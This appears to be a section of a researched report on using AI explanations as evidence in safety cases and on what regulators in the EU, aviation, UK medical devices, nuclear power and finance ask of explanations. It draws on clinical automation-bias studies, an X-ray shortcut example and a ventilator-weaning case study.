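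Researchers should measure decisions rather than rely on trust ratings. In the strep throat study, clinicians agreed with the AI more often than with the checklist but gave it similar or lower trust ratings. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring performance and recovery from errors. It also describes showing the prediction and the explanation in separate stages, so researchers can see which one changed the decision.

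Studies should report both the share of correct advice that people followed and the share of wrong advice that they overrode, because a warning could make people reject more wrong advice simply by making them reject more advice overall. They should also report accuracy separately for older and younger patients, for the same reason that developers report a model's accuracy by group.

Judging from the width of the confidence interval in the JAMA trial, a trial of the same design would need roughly 4,300 clinicians for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.3 points, or about 900 for a difference of 5 points. If each clinician saw more cases, the trial would need fewer clinicians, and they would have more time to notice a pattern.

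Other safeguards need the same kind of test. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested hiding wrong predictions instead of explaining them. In a survey of 259 clinicians, treatment decisions for the conditions the model got wrong were 62% accurate without AI, 50% accurate when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, and 55% accurate when the message "the model defers to you" replaced them. With that message, clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI, perhaps because they took the message to mean that the patient did not have the disease.

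## Using explanations as evidence in a safety case

Explanations do not reliably help operators catch a biased model's mistakes, so developers must look for faults before release and show an assessor how thoroughly they searched. In industries such as nuclear power, rail and aviation, developers present this work in a safety case. Explanations can support parts of the safety case, mostly by suggesting what to test.

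### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model detects at least 90% of pneumonia cases at this hospital". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes a fact. An argument connects the evidence to the claim, for instance by showing that the tested patients resemble those the hospital will treat. Developers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly.

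Many developers draw the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that uses rectangles for claims, circles for evidence and a diamond under any unfinished part. The diagram also records the argument's setting and assumptions. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the argument holds only in that setting and under those assumptions.

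A defeater is a reason to doubt the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a diagnosis that changes when someone erases the hospital tag. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as wrong labels in the test set. An undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning. For example, accurate results from one hospital may not support a claim about ten.

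According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until its developers have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The people who write the case usually want the system approved, so they may overlook doubts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore recommends a documented search for defeaters, which can include a countercase, an argument for the opposite of the main claim. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why the team raised or dismissed each doubt, so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

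### What machine learning lacks

Engineers normally write a specification for safety-critical software and then verify that the program meets it. In machine learning, examples largely replace the specification. Developers can state how often a model must be right, but they usually cannot write down how it should get from an X-ray to a diagnosis.

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York adapted safety cases to machine learning with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages cover the model's role, its requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. Their example is a car's stop-sign detector, which must find a sign within 80 meters in 95% of video frames, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1%, and locate signs to within 1.2 meters. It must also work in listed levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage,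 which can combine in up to 1,728 ways. None of these requirements specifies which parts of the image the detector should use.

AMLAS requires data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The tagged X-ray dataset from the first section has equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, so it could pass some of these checks despite containing a shortcut. AMLAS also requires independent verification data with extra cases that are difficult but realistic. Untagged X-rays of ill patients would expose the fault, but someone must first realize that these are difficult cases. The AMLAS argument patterns include no explanation step that might help them realize this.

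AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labeled examples. Generative AI makes a safety case harder to support because, as Lee and colleagues note, developers discover some of its abilities only after training, and an outside supplier may update the model without notice. Evidence about the old version may then no longer apply.

### Where explanations can enter

Ward's *Interpretability requirements* lists uses for explanations throughout a system's life. Explanations can help developers identify hazards, which are situations that could cause harm. If a cluster of heatmaps highlights hospital tags, the team can record "misses ill patients without a tag" as a possible hazard and test for it.

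Explanations can also help developers judge whether the training data are adequate. If a model misses an ill patient and nearly all the training examples that most influenced that prediction have tags, the dataset may contain too few untagged ill patients. During verification, a counterfactual can show whether removing a lesion changes a single patient's diagnosis as it should.

After an incident, investigators can run the same version of the model on the same X-ray and check whether adding a tag would have changed the answer. McDermid and colleagues suggest using explanations of critical decisions to update the safety case while the system is in use. New hazards appear during use. Paterson and colleagues report that an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer sometimes identified the cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue, which its designers had not anticipated.

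Explanations can change after release even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model adds 0.6 to its output whenever an X-ray has a tag. If the share of tagged X-rays rises from 50% to 80%, the tag's average score in the explanations rises from 0.30 to 0.48. This change is still a useful warning, because the hospital's X-rays no longer resemble those in the safety case.

### A safety argument for taking patients off ventilators

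*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) uses explanations in a partial safety argument for a network that predicts whether intensive-care patients are ready to come off a ventilator. Removing the breathing tube too early can force doctors to reinsert it urgently, while leaving it in too long raises the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore that the prediction be timely.

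The argument covered the data, the choice of algorithm, training, and verification and validation. The team justified using an opaque network because it had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, the best of the readable models they tested. They then used a different kind of explanation for each of three further questions.

The team had to decide whether to train on patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours. It trained one network with these patients and one without, then examined a test patient for whom the two networks gave different predictions. The network trained with the group wrongly predicted that this patient was ready to have the tube removed. Influence functions showed that three of the 15 training examples that most harmed this prediction came from the group, and that more of the group's influential examples were harmful than helpful. The team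 excluded the whole group from training.

This is weak evidence for excluding these patients. It concerns one test patient, and if the group made up a fifth of the training data, 15 examples picked at random would include about three of its members. Hospitals will also still treat such patients, so a complete safety case would need to report the network's accuracy on them.

Jia and colleagues then used DeepLIFT to check whether the network relied on medically sensible information. The highest average scores were for the patient's sedation level, the oxygen supply, the ventilator mode and two measures of airway pressure, all consistent with clinical evidence. As in one of the ventilator networks described earlier, age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. But if the averages included both positive and negative scores, a feature that added 0.2 for half the patients and subtracted 0.2 for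 the rest would also average zero.

Jia and colleagues generated three counterfactuals for one patient to examine robustness. The smallest changes they found that reversed the prediction involved 5 of the 25 features. They treat this as evidence of robustness for that patient only. Even that may be too strong, because there could be a smaller change they did not find.

All three counterfactuals changed the ventilator mode and added a successful breathing trial. Staff choose the mode and run the trial, so both may show that staff already consider the patient nearly ready. If so, the network could be partly repeating their judgment, much as the pneumothorax classifiers seemed to recognize a chest drain. Clinicians reviewing feature rankings might miss this problem because both features make medical sense.

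Jia and colleagues left the data and technical-validation branches of the argument undeveloped and marked others as incomplete. They conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot assure safety on their own, and that clinical trials will often be necessary.

### Showing that an explanation suits its purpose

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument that a system is interpretable enough for its setting. Developers must show that they chose a suitable explanation method, that the right people receive its results at the right time and place, and that those people can understand the format. The argument about the method includes a separate claim that the method is faithful enough to the model.

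Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One network turns a scan into a map of the tissues, and a second makes a diagnosis from the map. Ward and Habli consider this structure faithful by definition because clinicians see the actual intermediate step. Clinicians do see what the second network receives, but the first network could still use a scanner artifact to draw the map. The pattern also supports a claim about interpretability rather than safety, so a tag-only model with a clear, faithful explanation could satisfy it completely.

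### A proposal for the NHS

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to safety documents that England's National Health Service (NHS) already uses. The two relevant standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organizations that deploy health software, are based on the assumption that software behaves predictably. The proposal adds five checkpoints but no new documents.

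| Checkpoint | Document | Evidence from explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Hazard log | Features that matter most across the dataset, and signs of bias |
| Validation and verification | Clinical risk management file | Explanations of single cases and counterfactual checks |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinical evaluation report | Whether clinicians can understand and use the explanations |
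| Risk control and safety justification | Clinical safety case | A summary linking the findings to risks and safeguards |
| Monitoring after release | Surveillance plan and reports | Changes in explanations over time |

Gigiu illustrates the idea with a simulated warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SHAP scores suggested that the model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The hazard log therefore included the risk that the model would miss patients with unusual symptoms. After retraining on additional data, the scores were more balanced, and LIME's explanations of individual predictions matched medical expectations.

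The example shows where each finding would go in a safety case, but not that the retrained model is safer. Its evidence for the correction is mainly of the same kind that revealed the problem. A real safety case would also need to show that the model now misses fewer patients with unusual symptoms. Gigiu describes explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and notes that nobody has tested the proposal in a working NHS setting.

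### A worked argument for the X-ray model

Suppose developers have corrected the tagged X-ray model and want to claim that it does not rely on acquisition marks. These are marks that staff or equipment add to an image, such as hospital tags, side letters and padding. The developers have X-rays from hospitals A, B and C, and collect three kinds of evidence:

- They cluster the heatmaps of 3,000 X-rays and find no cluster centered on a mark.
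- They add, remove or swap marks on 600 other X-rays. No answer changes, and the average change in the output is 0.01, the same as for control edits.
- They measure accuracy on 250 X-rays for each combination of illness and tag. It ranges from 89% to 92%.

If the 600 X-rays are a random sample, the developers can be 95% confident that these edits would change fewer than 0.5% of answers. The lowest accuracy for any group, 89%, has a margin of error of about four percentage points. These are good results, but three doubts remain.

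| Doubt | How the developers reduce it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a mark that nobody listed (rebutting) | They plant artificial marks in copies of the training data, train 60 models that rely on them, and run the same search. It finds 51 of the 60 marks. | The search misses some marks, and real ones may be harder to find than planted ones. |
| The heatmaps are unfaithful (undermining) | They use heatmaps only to choose what to test, and base the claim on the edits and group accuracy. | The edits cover only listed marks, and an edited X-ray may look unnatural to the model. |
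| Other hospitals have different marks (undercutting) | They limit the claim to A, B and C, and repeat the tests before release anywhere else. | One of the three hospitals may buy a new scanner. |

The first test gives a detection rate of 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 92%. The developers should also run the search on models without planted marks, because a search that flagged every model would detect all 60.

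The three original kinds of evidence could all miss a model that relied on scanner grain. The heatmaps might still highlight the lungs, editing the tags would change nothing, and accuracy could be equal with and without tags. A colleague writing a countercase might raise this possibility and ask for the model's accuracy on ill and on healthy patients for each scanner. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how a safety case gains new claims and evidence as its developers address such doubts.

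### Why the claim must be narrow

The developers can now support a weak claim: "On X-rays from hospitals A, B and C, our search found no reliance on acquisition marks, and the same search detected 85% of planted marks." An assessor can check the claim by repeating the search or planting different marks.

Explanations cannot support the claim that the model "reasons correctly". That claim, like any claim that no fault exists, covers more than developers can test. Testing it would also require a specification of correct reasoning, which machine learning lacks. McDermid and colleagues add that explanations describe how a model produces an output but do not justify it. Even with a perfectly faithful explanation, people would still have to decide whether the model's reasons were good.

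The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* also distinguishes between accurate predictions, medically plausible explanations, faithful explanations, explanations that users understand, and benefit to patients. Evidence for one does not establish the others. In the ventilator study, for example, the medically sensible rankings supported the claim that the explanations were plausible but did not show that using the network would help patients.

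The search result alone does not establish the developers' original claim that the model does not rely on acquisition marks at these hospitals. Accepting that claim means judging that the remaining doubts are small enough for the intended use. A hospital might reasonably accept them if the model only sets the order in which a radiologist reads the X-rays and the radiologist reads all of them promptly. If the hospital sends patients home based on the model's output, without a radiologist's review, it should require much stronger evidence.

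### Does good testing make explanations unnecessary?

Ghassemi, Oakden‐Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that rigorous testing, within and outside the original setting, is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They warned against requiring clinical models to be explainable because current explanation methods can fail when doctors use them to make decisions about individual patients.

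*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) adds that people tend to interpret explanations as statements about causes. A doctor who sees a high importance score for blood pressure may wrongly conclude that lowering the patient's blood pressure would reduce their risk. Doctors may also trust a model because its explanation confirms their beliefs, or reject a good model because its explanation does not. The paper recommends basing trust in a model on validation and on studies of how the model affects medical decisions.

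In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that developers don't have to choose between testing and explanation. They agree that explanations cannot replace trials. But trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients, so explanations could save effort by ruling out implausible models beforehand. They consider explanations more useful for health records than for images, because a doctor knows what a glucose reading means, but an explanation that highlights a kidney in an image does not prove that the model recognized a kidney.

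Critics of explainability also compare AI with medicines. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, so these critics see no reason to treat AI differently. Cinà and colleagues reply that medicine already requires specialist knowledge to operate complex equipment such as X-ray machines, because users must control the ways it can fail. AI also differs from drugs because an X-ray model's input changes with the scanner, while a drug's chemical composition is the same in every hospital. A successful trial of the model at one hospital may therefore be a poorer guide to its performance at another than a drug trial would be.

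The evidence so far favors critics of using explanations in decisions about individual patients. In the JAMA trial, clinicians became less accurate when they used a biased model, and explanations did not restore their accuracy. The case for explanations is stronger during development, because testers can measure accuracy only for groups they have thought to record, and explanations can suggest others. In the COVID-19 study, heatmaps helped the researchers decide to test the side markers.

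Such examples show that explanations can be useful, but not that they are necessary. A careful comparison of the hospitals' images might have led to the same test. Researchers could test whether explanations are needed by giving two groups of auditors the same models with hidden shortcuts and the same number of hours. One group would have only the data and the models' outputs, while the other would also have explanations. The researchers could then compare how many shortcuts each group confirmed and how much time it spent on false leads.

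## What regulators ask of explanations

Regulators have not settled the dispute over whether good testing makes explanations unnecessary. Their documents usually identify who should receive an explanation and what that person should be able to do with it, but they rarely require evidence that the explanation is accurate. Many of these documents are guidance, proposals or commissioned research, so they show what regulators are considering more than what the law requires.

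### Four duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. The European Commission points out in *AI Act* that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether the decision was unfair, for example in hiring. The Act's main duties cover high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Providers develop these systems or sell them under their own names, and deployers use them.

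| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, and take steps against them |
| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions and override it |
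| 86 | Deployer | Give people affected by certain decisions a clear and meaningful explanation |

Article 10 comes closest to requiring a search for shortcuts. If a hospital tag leads a model to miss ill patients, that bias is likely to harm health, so the provider would have to look for it. But the article covers the data, not which features of the data the trained model relies on.

Under Article 13, the instructions for deployers must state the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe, but only "where applicable", the system's ability to explain its output. This seems to allow a system with no such ability, as long as deployers can still interpret its output.

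Article 14 depends on the assumption that a well-informed person can catch errors. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using any available interpretation tools, and must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. In the JAMA trial, however, heatmaps that revealed a biased model's fault did not restore clinicians' accuracy. Supplying an interpretation tool therefore does not prove that oversight will work.

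The right to an explanation in Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not necessarily how the model calculated its output. A bank might comply by telling an applicant that a credit score counted heavily against the loan, and that income and existing debts were the other main factors.

The right also covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those for critical infrastructure. An X-ray model is usually high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list, so a misdiagnosed patient would usually have no right to an explanation under this article.

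### When the duties start

In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Articles 10, 13 and 14 apply to these systems from the same dates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only given itself more time.

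Article 86 is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. Even if that date still stands, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. People may therefore be unable to use the right before December 2027.

The Act's requirements do not apply directly to aircraft and cars, but EU authorities must take those requirements into account when writing aviation and vehicle rules. Under the amendment, the requirements no longer apply directly to machinery either. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, report that the Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI safeguards into machinery law.

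Ståhl and Romani illustrate the stakes with a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a person. The driver gets no warning that explains the failure, and no one can tell from any record whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written much more detailed objectives for explanations than the AI Act contains. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, separates the explanations that developers and investigators need from those that operators need.

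The first kind is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. It should help them connect inputs to outputs, detect bias remaining in the trained model, and check that the model has no unintended behavior. EASA suggests methods such as heatmaps and local approximation (used by LIME), but calls its list illustrative. Heatmaps can mark a watermark whether or not a model relies on it, so naming a suitable method does not establish that bias detection works.

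EASA considers explanations impractical unless developers have already established confidence in the system's performance, and it does not treat them as a substitute for testing. It also wants systems to record enough data for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. On an aircraft, the recording must be in crashworthy memory.

The second kind of explanation is for people such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. How much they need depends on what the system does:

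- A display that helps pilots spot other aircraft needs no explanations beyond what existing rules require.
- A system that recommends where to divert a flight should explain its recommendation, because the pilot has to decide whether to follow it.
- A fully autonomous aircraft has no operator who needs an explanation during the flight.

The explanation must let the recipient judge whether a decision is appropriate. It might include the system's goal, the weight it gave each factor and the sources of its data. The right time to explain depends on the situation. A system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew before doing so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the explanation can come afterward.

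EASA assumes here that operators can recognize a bad decision from its explanation. The experiments with clinicians and members of the public give reason to doubt this, although they did not include pilots trained on a particular system. EASA also suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those with low trust may request more. This could reduce workload, but it could also make bad decisions harder to recognize, because pilots who trust the system too much would get the least information.

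A further objective requires applicants to ensure the "validity" of each explanation. EASA describes how an applicant might comply on clarity, relevance, level of detail and timing, but it gives no method for validity. An applicant could argue that an explanation is valid because experts find it sensible, but this would not show that it is faithful.

This guidance is not yet law. On November 10, 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for detailed AI specifications. EASA describes it as a response to the section of the AI Act that contains Articles 10, 13 and 14. Slides by EASA representative David Waller (in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*) link the agency's ethics objectives to those articles, including the duty to examine data for bias.

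EASA's proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on September 10 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA still had to respond to them. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was still to come. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* had said it was planned for 2026.

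In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance covering advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. In a paper for an aviation conference that September, EASA (2026) warned other authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." It suggested asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

### Medical devices

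The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on explanations in March 2025 with experts from the NHS, industry and universities. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports their views and is not formal policy. Participants wanted different explanations for different people:

| Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Developers | Find and fix faults |
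| Regulators | Check that the device is safe and works as intended |
| Clinicians | Decide whether a recommendation fits medical practice |
| Patients | Understand decisions about their health and give informed consent |

They considered descriptions of the whole model more useful to regulators, and explanations of single outputs more useful to clinicians. They also warned that too much detail can overwhelm people and that too little can encourage blind trust.

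The workshop used OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments, as a case study. One part of OncoFlow extracts information from patients' records, and another matches it to treatments. Participants wanted its explanations to list both the sources it had used and those that were missing. Otherwise, a clinician might see a logical chain of reasoning without realizing that the system had never received an important test result. Even a complete medical record may omit a patient's preferences or home circumstances.

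Participants were less certain how to check an explanation's accuracy. They noted that SHAP and LIME depend on models that themselves need explaining. They suggested comparing several methods, checking whether the results seem plausible to clinicians, and testing explanation tools with users, though none of these checks would establish that an explanation is faithful.

The workshop report also describes BS/AAMI 34971:2023, a standard for managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices. Where possible, explanations should show the weight given to each input. If a system is too opaque for a full explanation, the manufacturer should justify this and provide other safeguards.

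The transparency principles that the US FDA published with the MHRA and Health Canada in 2024 are also nonbinding. The agencies ask manufacturers to consider who needs information about a device, why they need it, what it should contain, and where, when and how to provide it. That information includes the device's intended use, its performance and, when available, its logic.

US law gives explanations a more direct role for some software that advises doctors. Such software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. Like Article 14, this condition depends on people being able to use an explanation to catch mistakes. The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images, so the X-ray models in the earlier sections would not qualify.

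### Nuclear power, finance and road vehicles

Other sectors focus more on limiting the harm an opaque model can do. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultant's report rather than a set of requirements. Adelard warns that opaque decisions and the lack of a specification make hazards very difficult to analyze, and that testing can only partly compensate.

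Adelard expects that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose AI faults as they emerge. This role would be demanding, but Adelard also recommends analyzing the whole system before the AI component and discusses automatic monitors that limit what the AI can do. For example, a monitor can block any command outside a safe temperature range, even if nobody knows why the AI issued it.

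*Managing explanations* (2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, makes a similar argument about finance. The paper gives its authors' views, not official BIS policy. It warns that explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. Most existing guidance on financial models does not mention explainability, but its requirements for documentation, validation and independent review may still be hard to meet for complex models.

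The paper accepts that regulators may need to allow less explainable models that perform better, provided banks manage the risks. Some models calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Regulators could restrict the use of these models to certain types of risk or set an output floor. If the standard formula requires $100 million and the floor is 70%, the bank must hold at least $70 million, even if its model calculates $40 million. The floor limits the damage from an undetected fault, but it would not help an applicant who is refused a loan because a different model relied on a shortcut.

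Earlier MHRA work, summarized in the workshop report, calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. A regulator could therefore ask a bank to compare its opaque model with the best interpretable one before accepting the loss of explainability.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is a voluntary specification that extends existing vehicle safety standards to AI in cars. Manufacturers who follow it must build an assurance argument, much like a safety case. They could use an explanation as evidence in that argument, but they would then need to justify relying on it.

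### Evidence that an explanation is accurate

| Document | Who receives the explanation | Purpose | What it requires or suggests about accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and human overseers | Interpret and override outputs | No specific test of an explanation's faithfulness |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | Understand the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" |
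| EASA guidance | Engineers, authorities, investigators and operators | Detect bias, investigate accidents and judge decisions | Applicants should ensure validity, but EASA gives no method |
| MHRA workshop | Developers, regulators, clinicians and patients | Find faults, assess safety and support decisions | Participants suggest comparing methods and checking plausibility |
| *Managing explanations* | Financial institutions and regulators | Manage the risks of models | Warns of inaccurate explanations and proposes other safeguards |

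EASA's validity objective comes closest to requiring evidence of faithfulness, and the agency could make it testable. For explanations meant to reveal bias, it could ask applicants to report how often the explanation highlights a planted shortcut, both in models that rely on the shortcut and in models that do not.

To test an explanation of a single decision, the applicant could change the factor that the explanation ranks highest. If a cockpit system recommends a diversion mainly because of a strong headwind, removing the headwind from its input should lower its score for diverting. The applicant should report the change in the score, because the system might still recommend diverting due to low fuel alone.
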